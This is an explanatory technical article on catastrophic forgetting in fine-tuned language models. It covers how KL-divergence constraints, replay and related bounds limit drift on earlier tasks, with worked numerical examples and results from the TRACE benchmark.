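# Limiting forgetting through the KL divergence on earlier prompts: constraints in the loss and choices of training data

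## Forgetting, KL divergence and training on a sequence of tasks

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier skills after training on new data. Language models are prone to it because developers usually train them more than once. For example, a team might fine-tune a general-purpose model to summarise meetings, later fine-tune it again to complete code, and find that its summaries have got worse. Retraining from scratch on all the data together would avoid this, but few teams can afford to do that for every new task.

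One family of methods limits forgetting by keeping the model's answers to prompts from earlier tasks close to what they were before. These methods measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Some build the constraint into the training objective, while others seek the same effect without changing the objective, by choosing what the model trains on.

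### A language model as a distribution over answers

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y. It cannot do so with a table. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows roughly 10^470 different texts of a hundred tokens. The network instead outputs one raw score, or logit, for each token that might come next, and a function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

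π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

To generate an answer, the software draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a dataset of prompts, each with a gold answer, the reference answer that comes with the dataset. The training loss is the cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the gold answer under the current weights θ:

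L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

An optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which is normally computed only on the answer tokens. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's commercial model of the same name, describes this standard practice of masking out the prompt tokens.

Plain SFT computes its loss only on the prompts in the current dataset, but the same weights produce the model's answers to every prompt. A training step that makes a meeting summary more probable therefore also shifts the answers to questions about finance or arithmetic, and the loss doesn't measure that shift.

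### Forgetting on the TRACE benchmark

Researchers study forgetting by training a model on a sequence of tasks. Each stage starts from the previous checkpoint, meaning the model's weights before training on the current task, and earlier data is unavailable unless some was stored. Wolfe, in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, describes joint training on all tasks as the upper bound that sequential methods try to reach.

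The usual score for forgetting is backward transfer (BWT), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced. Write a(i, j) for the accuracy on task i after training on task j. With N tasks,

BWT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ over i < N of [ a(i, N) − a(i, i) ]

This measure subtracts the accuracy on each task right after its own training from the accuracy on that task at the end of the sequence, then averages the differences over every task except the last, which has no later training. A negative value indicates forgetting, and a positive one means that later training improved the earlier tasks.

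Much of the work on language models uses the benchmark that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assembled in *TRACE*. It has eight datasets of 5,000 training examples each, chosen to be hard, varied, and new enough that most models had not already trained on them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters, on the datasets in the benchmark's fixed order, using plain SFT and nothing to prevent forgetting.

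| Task, in order | What the model must do | Score after its own stage | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | Classify the stance of Chinese social media posts | 55.89 | 46.23 |
| FOMC | Label central bank text dovish, hawkish or neutral | 73.69 | 28.41 |
| MeetingBank | Summarise council meetings | 68.30 | 59.23 |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | 66.80 | 63.09 |
| ScienceQA | Answer school science questions, with reasons | 95.09 | 85.74 |
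| NumGLUE-cm | Solve arithmetic problems | 62.96 | 61.64 |
| NumGLUE-ds | Solve arithmetic problems with a science setting | 77.92 | 77.15 |
| 20Minuten | Simplify German news | 39.93 | 39.93 |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues report a BWT of −13.93 for this model, but the scores in their table give about −11.3. The paper averages its results over three random seeds, so the detailed scores may come from a single run, but it does not explain the gap. The same procedure also caused forgetting in newer or different models of similar size, with a BWT of −10.85 on Qwen3-8B and −17.07 on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

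The losses are very uneven across tasks, with FOMC alone accounting for more than half of the total in the table. FOMC accuracy was 33.72 after the Python task, fell to 0.00 after ScienceQA, and rose to 65.78 after the next task, NumGLUE-cm. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33, so a loss of knowledge about monetary policy can hardly explain the zero by itself. The answer format is a likelier cause. The gold answers in ScienceQA consist of a letter followed by an explanation, while FOMC scoring requires an exact match with a bare letter. The answers in NumGLUE-cm are bare numbers, which would move the model back towards short replies. The final FOMC score of 28.41 is also below chance, so part of the average loss probably reflects a change in answering style too.

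BWT on TRACE therefore mixes lost knowledge with lost habits of response. Losing those habits is still harmful, since a user who needs a label fails to get one. BWT also mixes units, because the summarisation, code and simplification tasks use text-similarity scores rather than accuracy.

Training on the sequence also weakens skills outside it. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the eight tasks, its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 26.08 to 3.49.

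Ordinary development of language models seems to cause less forgetting than this. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of post-training, the training that follows the initial pass over web-scale text. They counted the questions that a model got right before and wrong after, correcting for lucky guesses. This measure is demanding because gains on some questions cannot cancel losses on others. Even so, common pipelines mostly showed low to moderate forgetting, where "moderate" meant 10 to 20 per cent of questions. This was far less than the continual-learning literature had led them to expect. The comparison is loose, because they tested knowledge from pretraining and not tasks from earlier fine-tuning. But the OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained narrowly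 on code, forgot a lot, which suggests that narrow data may increase forgetting. TRACE is a more extreme case because it trains models on one narrow kind of data at a time.

### KL divergence in two directions

To limit the change in a model's answers one first has to measure it. Let p be the reference distribution, say the answers of the previous checkpoint to some prompt, and q the distribution of the model in training. The KL divergence of q from p is

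KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over all answers y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally gives a different number, so both directions have names. Forward KL is KL(reference || trained model), an average over the reference's outputs. Reverse KL is KL(trained model || reference), an average over the trained model's own outputs.

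Suppose the old model gives two answers to a prompt with probability 0.5 each, and after training the new model gives them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat:

- Forward KL: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61 nats
- Reverse KL: 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 ≈ 0.64 nats

Forward KL is larger because half of its weight falls on the answer that the new model has almost stopped giving. If the probability of that answer falls further, to 0.0001, forward KL rises to 3.9 nats, and it keeps growing without limit as the probability approaches zero. Reverse KL rises only to 0.69 and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693, in this example. Forward KL therefore penalizes the new model more heavily than reverse KL does for dropping answers that the reference used to give.

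Suppose instead that the old model again splits its probability between two answers but gives a third only one chance in a million. After training, the new model gives the third answer 30 per cent of the time and the first two 35 per cent each. Forward KL is only about 0.36 nats, since both old answers are still common. Reverse KL is about 3.5 nats, because the new model often produces an answer that the old one practically never did. A model changes in this way when it starts adding explanations to its answers to bare-letter questions. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the two penalties in the same terms, with forward KL penalising too little probability on what the reference supports and reverse KL penalising outputs that are unlikely under the reference.

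The two directions also differ in how strongly they pull the model back. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the gradients with respect to the logits. For forward KL, the gradient is q − p. For reverse KL, it is q times the amount by which log(q/p) exceeds its average under q. In the two-answer example, the forward gradient has size 0.49 on each logit, about eleven times the reverse gradient's 0.045. Once an answer has become rare, the factor q makes the reverse gradient tiny, so a reverse KL penalty does little to restore the answer and works better when applied early, before the answer becomes rare.

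Textbooks call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a cluster of probable answers. Whether forward KL prevents forgetting depends on the reference distribution p. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) note in *Retaining by Doing* that SFT itself minimises forward KL, with the distribution behind the gold answers as p, because the cross-entropy equals that divergence plus a constant. SFT therefore trains the model to cover the new task's answers, which may make the old tasks' answers less probable.

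They illustrated this with bell curves in place of language models, one curve for old knowledge and another for a new task. When the trained distribution could form only a single bell, training it to the same level on the new task lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When it started with two bells, forward KL still lost 0.12, while reverse KL moved the spare bell and left the old one largely intact. They think the second case is closer to a real language model, which seems right, though two bell curves are far simpler than a network with billions of weights. The experiment concerns the divergence from a new target, whereas the two-answer arithmetic applies directly to a penalty on the divergence from the old model.

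The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers can't be computed directly, because that would require a sum over 10^470 texts. The chain rule for KL divergence, which Aboulalaâ states, gives a way around this, since the divergence equals the sum over token positions of the expected divergence between the models' next-token distributions. The partial answers used to compare the models must come from the first distribution in the formula. For forward KL this is the reference, so stored answers from a frozen earlier model can be used throughout training. Reverse KL needs fresh samples because they must come from the model being trained, which keeps changing.

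### Terms and choices common to the methods

Drift means the KL divergence between a model's output distributions before and after training, on a stated set of prompts. Old prompts are inputs from tasks on which the model trained earlier; several papers call them "historical prompts". Researchers study drift on old prompts because it is mathematically linked to performance. For instance, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound, in terms of this divergence, on the reward a model can lose on an old task.

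An anchor is a fixed or slowly changing model that a method keeps the trained model close to. The previous checkpoint is the obvious choice. A teacher is a model whose output probabilities serve as training targets for another model, the student. A teacher can also be the anchor, and it can be an earlier checkpoint or a larger model with skills the student lacks.

A replay buffer is a small set of old prompts with answers that the trainer mixes into the data for the new task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato kept such a store, which they called "episodic memory", and filled it with the last few examples of each task. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, or from a very recent copy of it. Gold answers written by people or by another model are off-policy, and the model itself may hardly ever produce them.

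Lopez-Paz and Ranzato pointed out early on that anchoring predictions on old tasks exactly where they were also prevents later learning from improving them, which makes positive backward transfer impossible. They preferred to require only that the loss on stored examples not rise. Methods based on KL divergence reduce the problem by allowing some drift, and the amount has to be tuned.

Four choices describe any of these methods. One is the set of prompts on which the method limits drift. Forgetting depends on drift on old prompts, but a trainer may no longer have them and may have to use the new task's prompts or general text instead.

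Another choice is the anchor, which also sets the period over which a method limits drift. Using the weights from one training step ago limits the drift per update, but many small permitted changes can add up to a large one. A method can limit this cumulative drift by using a checkpoint from the start of the stage or of the whole sequence.

Theoretical work has not settled on which direction of the KL divergence to use. The bound in *RL Forgets!* uses the forward KL from the old model, while Chen, Zhu and colleagues state theirs using the reverse KL between successive updates.

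The last choice is whether to enforce the limit through the loss or the training data. A loss-side method adds a term or a constraint to the training objective, typically a coefficient β times a KL divergence from the anchor. A data-side method keeps plain cross-entropy and limits drift by the choice of training examples, for instance by replaying old prompts or rewriting the new task's answers in the model's own words. Chen, Zhu and colleagues group rewritten answers with the loss-side methods because rewriting changes the target of the loss, but the loss function stays the same. The *Command A* report, on a production model, describes cruder versions of both methods, regularising SFT either with a small share of pretraining data in the mix or with a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones.

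A KL term in the loss requires the anchor's probabilities during training, which usually means running a second model at every step. Replaying a model's own answers requires one round of generation between stages, followed by ordinary SFT. But replay acts only on the replayed part of each batch and, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues concede, leaves the gradient from the new task unconstrained.

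## How drift on old prompts limits the loss of performance

Loss-side and data-side methods both assume that a model will still do its old tasks about as well if its answers to old prompts have hardly changed. Mao-Lin Luo and colleagues express this assumption as an inequality and prove it in full in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. The proof is short, and although they wrote it for reinforcement learning, it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) prove almost the same result for a different training method in *CRAFT*.

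The inequality is weak for long answers because it contains a square root. Chen, Zhu and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the loss on an old task rises at most in proportion to the drift. This rule does not always hold, although an exact version holds in one special case.

### The square-root bound

For a given prompt from an old task, let P be the previous checkpoint's distribution over answers, and Q the distribution after further training. An evaluator gives each answer a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. Let B be the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. For accuracy, B = 1. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models with a reward that also deducted 0.5 for answers of fewer than 20 words, so B was 1.5.

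**Reward and total variation.** The total variation between P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ | P(y) − Q(y) |

which is the amount of probability that has to move between answers to turn P into Q. Moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another changes the expected reward by at most B times that amount. The expected reward on this prompt therefore changes by at most B · TV(P, Q).

In the earlier example, the model gave two answers with probability 0.5 each and later gave them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The total variation between these distributions is 0.49, so accuracy on the prompt can fall by at most 49 points. It falls by exactly that much, from 50 to 1 per cent, if the correct answer is the one the model almost stopped giving.

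**Pinsker's inequality.** This standard result links total variation to the KL divergence, measured in nats:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P || Q) / 2 )

In the example, the forward KL of 1.61 nats gives a limit of 0.90, well above the true value of 0.49. Total variation is the same in both directions, so the reverse KL also gives a limit, and its 0.64 nats give a closer one of 0.56. The forward KL gives the closer limit for the model that began to give a formerly near-impossible answer 30 per cent of the time. The total variation there is 0.30, and the forward KL gives a limit of 0.42. The reverse KL gives 1.33, which is useless because total variation cannot exceed 1. This part of the theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer one direction.

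A task's score is an average over many prompts. By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so a limit for the whole task can be computed from the average drift. This limit is looser when drift is uneven. For example, an average drift of 0.02 nats gives a limit of 10 points, but if all of that drift were on one prompt in ten, the limits for the separate prompts would average only 3.2 points.

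**The chain rule.** This rule splits the divergence over a whole answer into a sum over its tokens. If answers have at most H tokens, the sum is H times the mean divergence per token along the old model's answers. Putting the steps together gives

| change in expected reward | ≤ B · √( (H/2) · mean token KL )

Hossen and colleagues state the bound with B = 1 and leave the divergence as a total over the answer.

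### How much loss the bound permits

Suppose B = 1 and answers have 200 tokens. A mean KL of 0.0001 nats per token is then 0.02 nats per answer, and the bound permits a loss of 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound permits a loss of 100 points, which is no restriction. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy that the bound permits at three answer lengths.

| Mean token KL (nats) | 1 token | 200 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
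|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.07 points | 1 point | 3.2 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.7 points | 10 points | 32 points |
| 0.01 | 7.1 points | no limit | no limit |

The last column uses the longest completion that Luo and colleagues allowed in training. The same level of drift can give a useful guarantee for a task like FOMC, where the answer is one letter, but no guarantee for a council-meeting summary.

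Actual losses can come close to the limit set by the bound. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and all its drift falls on the choice between the right answer and a wrong one. A fall in accuracy from 50 to 40 per cent then corresponds to a drift of 0.0204 nats, for which the bound permits a loss of 10.1 points. If the first token decides whether an answer is right, a drift of 2 nats on that token is enough to take accuracy from 90 per cent to below 8, even though this averages only 0.01 nats per token over 200 tokens.

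The same 2 nats could also leave the summaries as good as before, if the model spread them over 200 tokens by slightly changing its preferred phrasing. The KL divergence weighs a change by its probability, regardless of whether the change matters to the evaluator. This is the main reason the bound poorly predicts how much a given model will forget.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, a somewhat tighter limit holds. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result, grouping outcomes together never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) applies it to pass from a model's whole generation process to the final output. Grouping all right answers together and all wrong answers together shows that the divergence between the old and new chances of being right is at most the drift.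 The same holds for accuracies averaged over prompts, because the KL divergence is convex. With a drift of 0.02 nats, a model that was right 99 per cent of the time can lose only about 3.4 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 10 for a model that was right half the time. The general formula therefore overstates the possible loss on tasks that the model had mastered.

The bound doesn't cover accuracy under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, although this is a common measure of performance. Hossen and colleagues point out that near a tie, a tiny drift can change the output. If two answers have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 and these swap, the drift is only 0.000008 nats, but greedy accuracy on that prompt can fall from 100 per cent to zero. Luo and colleagues evaluated their models with greedy decoding (temperature zero), so strictly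 speaking their proposition doesn't cover the accuracies they report. Near-ties are probably rare enough on most tasks that average accuracy changes much less than this, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

The bound does not cover the cross-entropy loss, because the proof needs a reward with a finite range and the loss can grow without limit as the probability of the gold answer approaches zero. Suppose this probability falls from 0.001 to one in a billion. Drift is only about 0.013 nats and accuracy falls by 0.1 points, but the loss on that answer rises by 13.8 nats. *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* therefore restricts its bound to scores with a finite range, and notes that the loss would need a further condition, such as a minimum probability for the gold answer.

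### The claim that forgetting is proportional to drift

Chen, Zhu and colleagues nevertheless start from a bound on the loss. For a sufficiently small training update, they write that the rise in cross-entropy on an old task is at most

C · (average reverse KL between the new and old weights' outputs, on that task's prompts)

plus a remainder that shrinks faster than the square of the change in weights. C is a constant that depends on the smoothness of the loss.

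If true, this would be much more useful than the square-root bound when drift is small. Halving the drift would halve the maximum forgetting the bound allows, whereas the square-root bound would fall by only 29 per cent. It would also justify using drift on old prompts as a direct proxy for forgetting.

The bound has been credited to *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), but the central finding there is an empirical regularity about prompts from the new task rather than old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned models in many ways and found that the forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 96 per cent of the variance in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent with language models. They write that they "still lack a mechanistic account" of the connection.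 *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which studies a form of self-distillation, lists the relation as an assumption, which seems right.

Whatever its origin, the proportional bound can be tested by comparing how the two sides behave when a training step is small. The KL divergence is zero when the weights have not changed, and it cannot be negative, so it is flat at that point. Its leading term is quadratic. For a change Δ in the weights,

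KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each direction of change in the weights. Both directions of the KL have this same leading term, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues derive it themselves later in their paper.

The old task's loss has no such reason to be flat. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, splits its change into two parts:

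change in loss = gradient · Δ + ½ · Δᵀ H Δ

Here the gradient is the gradient of the old task's loss at the old weights, and H is a weighted average of that loss's curvature along the path from the old weights to the new ones. The gradient term is proportional to the size of the step, so unless the gradient is zero, this term is larger than any quadratic term once the step is small enough.

The loss on an old task can rise by much more than the KL divergence on its prompts, even in a model with two possible answers and one adjustable logit. In this example, the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, but the first answer is correct 80 per cent of the time in the old task's data. Training on other data lowers the first answer's logit by 0.1 relative to the second's. The first answer's probability falls to 0.475 and the old task's loss rises by about 0.031 nats, but the KL divergence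 is only 0.00125 nats in either direction.

| Step in the logit, away from the first answer | Rise in the old loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03125 | 0.00125 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.00301 | 0.0000125 | 241 |
| 0.001 | 0.000300 | 0.000000125 | 2,401 |

For a small step of size s, the ratio is about 1 + 2.4/s, which grows without limit as s shrinks. So no constant C works for all small steps, which are the steps the bound is meant for. The remainder cannot make up the difference, because it shrinks faster than s² while the missing term is proportional to s.

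A step of 0.1 in the opposite direction would produce the same KL divergence but lower the old loss by about 0.029 nats. This is because the loss depends on the direction in which the outputs moved as well as the distance, and drift measures only the distance.

The square-root bound holds in this example. The first answer is right 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent of the time, so B, the range of the expected reward, is 0.6. For a drift of 0.00125 nats, the bound permits a loss of 1.50 percentage points. When answers are sampled, expected accuracy falls from 50 to about 48.5 per cent, which is almost exactly the permitted loss. So even a better proof could not replace the square root with a bound proportional to drift in general, even for accuracy.

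### When the rise in loss equals the drift

There is still some truth in the proportional rule. The rise in the old task's loss is the average, over gold answers, of

log( old probability / new probability )

The forward KL is the average of the same quantity over answers sampled from the old model, so the two averages differ only in where the answers come from. If the targets are the old model's own answers, the rise in loss exactly equals the forward KL for steps of any size.

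Störk gives the general relation for cross-entropy:

rise in loss = average of (old probabilities − target probabilities) · (change in logits) + forward KL

In the two-answer example, the old model gave the first answer a probability of 0.5, while its frequency in the data was 0.8, a difference of −0.3. Multiplying this by the logit change of −0.1 gives 0.03, and adding the forward KL of 0.00125 gives the full rise in loss of 0.03125. The product is zero when the old model's probabilities match the frequencies in the old task's data. Störk calls a task in this state converged, and confirmed the relation numerically to machine precision.

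The proportional bound can also hold approximately under a weaker condition. The old weights must be a stationary point of the old task's loss, where its gradient is zero, and any change in the weights that raises this loss through its curvature must also change the model's outputs by a comparable amount. For a small step, the increase in loss and the KL divergence are then both approximately quadratic in the step, so the increase is at most about C times the divergence for some constant C.

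Ordinary fine-tuning probably doesn't meet these conditions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained each TRACE task for between three and seven passes over its data, which need not reach a stationary point. Even if training reached one for the training examples, the gradient on fresh prompts from the same task would probably not be zero. They also apply the bound to successive updates during a later task, and by the second update the weights have usually moved away from the stationary point. Once a model has begun to forget, the gradient of the old loss is usually nonzero, and further updates can increase that loss at a rate that the KL divergence per update doesn't capture.

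If training on the old task converged, drift should be measured from the checkpoint saved when that training ended. The rise in the old task's loss since then equals the forward KL from that checkpoint to the current model, regardless of how many updates came between. Measuring from the weights one update earlier does not give this equality.

### Small drifts that add up

The choice of starting point also matters for the square-root bound. If each update causes a drift of 0.000001 nats per answer, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in total variation to about 0.0007 per update. By the triangle inequality, in the worst case these changes add up, so a thousand updates can produce a total variation of up to about 0.7. The bound then allows accuracy to fall by about 70 points.

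A thousand small updates that all push in the same direction can take a model with two possible answers from being right 82.5 per cent of the time to being right 17.5 per cent of the time. The drifts of the separate updates add up to only 0.001 nats, but the cumulative drift, measured directly between the first and last model, is about 1 nat.

The gap arises because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved when steps are small. A thousand equal steps in the same direction therefore multiply the drift of one step by about a million. If the steps pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and the cumulative drift would typically be nearer to 0.001 nats, for which the bound limits the loss to 2.2 points. Training on a new task presumably falls between these cases, but its gradients tend to point in similar directions for long stretches, since otherwise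 the model would learn slowly.

A thousand updates is not many, since a model trained with the batch size and number of passes that Chen, Zhu and colleagues used on TRACE goes through roughly 1,400 after finishing the first task. To guarantee a loss of less than one point over a thousand updates that all push the same way, the drift per update would have to stay below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

Losses also build up from one task to the next. Hossen and colleagues trained a model of about one billion parameters on a stream of 15 tasks. Their method leaves the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its internal representations, which similar tasks share. While a new task trains, a forward KL penalty keeps the outputs close to those of the shared edit as it stood just before that task. The score on Py150, the Python completion task, fell from 42.9 to 19.3 over the rest of the stream:

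| Most recently trained task that changed the score | Py150 score |
|---|---|
| Py150 itself | 42.9 |
| ScienceQA | 40.3 |
| 20Minuten | 34.4 |
| DBpedia | 31.7 |
| Yahoo | 25.6 |
| AG News | 21.1 |
| BoolQA | 19.3 |

No single task lowered the score by more than 6.1 points, but together they removed more than half of it. This result comes from one random seed, and Py150 had the worst result of the 15 tasks. The penalty also acted on the new task's prompts rather than on Python prompts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of moving the anchor. It still shows how a sequence of modest losses can become a large one when each stage uses the previous stage's result as its reference.

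Limiting cumulative drift avoids this but requires a separate reference for each old task. Luo and colleagues measured drift by comparing the current model, on each earlier task's prompts, with the checkpoint from the end of that task's training. Anyone using the bound as a guarantee has to do the same, which means storing the old checkpoints or at least their outputs.

### Limits on improvement and the choice of method

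The square-root bound applies to the absolute change in reward, so it limits gains as well as losses. In the stream of 15 tasks, accuracy on C-STANCE, the Chinese stance task, rose from 51 to 56 per cent after the model trained on FOMC. If these were accuracies on sampled answers, a gain of five points would require a drift of at least 0.005 nats on the C-STANCE prompts. A tighter limit on drift would have ruled out this improvement along with any forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato made the same objection to holding old predictions fixed.

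However, a strict limit does not always prevent the model from learning the new task. Störk shows that whether the two goals conflict depends on how the tasks' prompts overlap. If the tasks share no prompts, a sufficiently flexible model can learn the new task without drifting on the old one. If the same prompts call for different answers in the two tasks, no single model can do both perfectly. In the extreme case, where two equally common tasks have identical prompts and contradictory answers, the best compromise is to give each answer half the time, which results in a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) on each task.

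TRACE looks much closer to the favourable case. The FOMC and ScienceQA prompts each specify the style of answer required, so a model could learn to use the right style for each. The collapse of FOMC accuracy after training on ScienceQA was therefore avoidable in principle. But the network shares its weights between the tasks, and ordinary SFT on ScienceQA doesn't penalise changes to its outputs on FOMC prompts.

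The bound gives no reason to prefer limiting drift through the loss or through the data, because its proof uses only the old and new distributions over answers to old prompts. Any training procedure that keeps these equally close has the same guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if the method controls cumulative drift on those prompts. Hossen and colleagues state that their KL penalty does not establish such control, because it acts on the new task's prompts. Replay does not guarantee it either, since the new task's gradient stays unconstrained. Luo and colleagues instead penalise changes to selected weights. In their tests, this produced less drift on old prompts and higher final accuracy than the same reinforcement learning method without the penalty. That agrees with the theory, although a single comparison of this kind can't show that the reduction in drift caused the whole gain.

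## Substitutes when old prompts are unavailable

A trainer can only limit drift on old prompts directly if some of those prompts are still available. A company that fine-tunes an open model rarely has the data its developers used, and privacy rules may require a team to delete customer data after training. Nobody has a complete list of prompts for the skills a model learned in pretraining. Without old prompts, a trainer has to control something else that tends to change along with the drift.

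One option is to limit drift on the new task's prompts, which are always available. Another is to penalize changes to the weights, with a heavier penalty on those that matter most to the old tasks. The model can also generate substitutes for the old data, as in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), but this is a form of replay.

### New-task drift as a predictor of forgetting

The case for using the new task's prompts comes mainly from Shenfeld and colleagues, who wanted to know why reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry and the use of software tools, training dozens of models with different settings. They used either SFT or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers per prompt and reinforces the better ones. They measured forgetting by the drop in score on six unrelated benchmarks,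 ranging from common-sense reasoning to Python programming. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Among models with similar skill on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for an explanation in a toy problem they call ParityMNIST, because training language models to convergence hundreds of times would have taken too much compute. In this problem, a small network receives an image of a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity counts as a correct answer. They first trained the network jointly on this task and on classifying pictures of clothing, using 500 images of each kind. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

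Many output distributions are perfectly accurate on the digit task. Suppose the network starts by answering every even image with 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, each with probability 0.2. A reward for correct parity does not favor changing these probabilities. SFT on data that labels every even image "0" might move them to 0.96 for "0" and 0.01 for each of the other four. Accuracy is 100 per cent in both cases, but after SFT the forward KL from the starting network is about 2.1 nats.

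In this experiment, the reinforcement learning runs and the SFT runs with two different labelling schemes all fell on a single curve when forgetting was plotted against the forward KL on digit images. Longer training tends to raise both the KL and forgetting, which would explain some correlation. But it also increases the change in the network's weights and internal activations, and those measures predicted forgetting much less well. The table gives the share of the variance in forgetting explained by a quadratic function of each quantity.

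| Change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, on new-task inputs | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, on new-task inputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation, on new-task inputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions, on new-task inputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, L2 distance weighted by Fisher information from old-task inputs | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
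| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit with language models (0.71) to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They call the relation an "empirical forgetting law". Reverse KL did almost as well in the toy problem, so these results give little reason to prefer one direction over the other. SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that the relation is causal.

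The table has no row for drift on the old task's inputs. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that measuring this drift is infeasible in large models because they have too many earlier tasks to list. That is fair for skills from pretraining, but in the toy problem they had the clothing images and could have measured it. Their results therefore don't show whether new-task drift predicts forgetting better than old-task drift does or is just easier to measure.

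The law concerns new prompts rather than old ones. It also uses the forward KL from the original model, whereas the bound that Chen, Zhu and colleagues credit to it uses the reverse KL between successive updates. *Denser ≠ Better* assumes the relation only between models that are equally successful on the new task.

### Why the relation might hold, and where it breaks down

Shenfeld and colleagues offer no mechanism, but a simple model shows how such a law could arise. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, and the logit between them is a weighted sum of the prompt's features. The new task's prompts have a single feature, with strength 1. The old task's prompts have the same feature with strength a, plus others that the new prompts lack. Training on the new task then changes only the weight of the shared feature. If this moves the new prompts' logit by s, it moves the old prompts'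 logit by a · s.

When both answers start at probability 0.5 and s is small, drift is about s²/8 on the new prompts and a²s²/8 on the old ones. With a = 0.5, drift on the old prompts is a quarter of drift on the new ones, regardless of which algorithm changed the weight. With a = 2, it is four times the drift on the new ones. With a = 0, there is no drift on the old prompts, however much the model changes on the new ones.

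In this model, new-task drift predicts forgetting very well for any one pair of tasks, but the curve is different for each pair. ParityMNIST involved only one pair. Even for one pair, the ratio may change in a real network, because the network learns new features as it trains. However, Shenfeld and colleagues did find a similar relationship in single updates. Training steps that caused more drift on digits also tended to point more in the direction that raised the loss on clothing.

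The relation looks weaker when the tasks and models vary. Chen, Razin and colleagues estimated the forward KL from the initial model on 100 evaluation examples per task and compared it with the drop in performance on other tasks. The correlation across all models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27 per cent of the variance. GRPO produced less drift and less forgetting than SFT, as the law would predict, but a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting.

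Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) report an even less favourable case in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained four chat models on documents containing new facts, either synthetic news stories or biomedical texts. Drift on the training text correlated moderately with forgetting for the news stories, but often negatively for the biomedical texts. These correlations are very uncertain because each setting had only six data points.

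Their test of a KL penalty is more informative. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of documents lowered its instruction-following score by nearly 15 points and its mathematics score by over 25. Across their settings, scores fell about as much when the fine-tuning loss included a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's outputs. One possible reason is that a model can predict the next word of a news story much as it did before while becoming worse at following instructions. In the simple model, this would correspond to a large value of *a*.

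### Does GRPO's KL term reduce forgetting?

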